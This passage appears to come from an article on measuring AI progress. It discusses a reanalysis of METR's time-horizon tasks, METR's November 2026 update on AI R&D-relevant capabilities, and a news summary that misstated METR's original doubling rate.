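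Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems and compared this with the time people needed. Difficulty rose steadily with task length over most of the range but hardly changed for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's horizons grew exponentially.

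The flat stretch affects how to interpret the two rates of 2025. Leading models crossed it between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024, so some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may have come from tasks that took people longer but were hardly any harder for AI. The later models kept up the faster pace, and they are a better test of it because they started from 60 minutes, beyond the flat stretch.

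### The November 2026 update

METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence on public models' ability to help with AI research, and its full title adds that such capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

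A proper test of the 89-day rate requires longer tasks, but adding them changes the scale again. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had warned that new, longer tasks may not become harder at the same steady rate as the old ones. If the new tasks include another range of lengths over which difficulty barely rises, models will progress through it quickly and growth will seem to speed up. To compare the new results with the January forecast, a judge would need estimates for older models, such as Opus 4.5, on the new tasks.

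She would also need the original record. Newsroom America's summary says that METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, but the March 2025 paper gave about seven months and mentioned a speed-up only as a possibility. A reader who relied on the summary would wrongly think that METR's main trend had predicted a four-month doubling.
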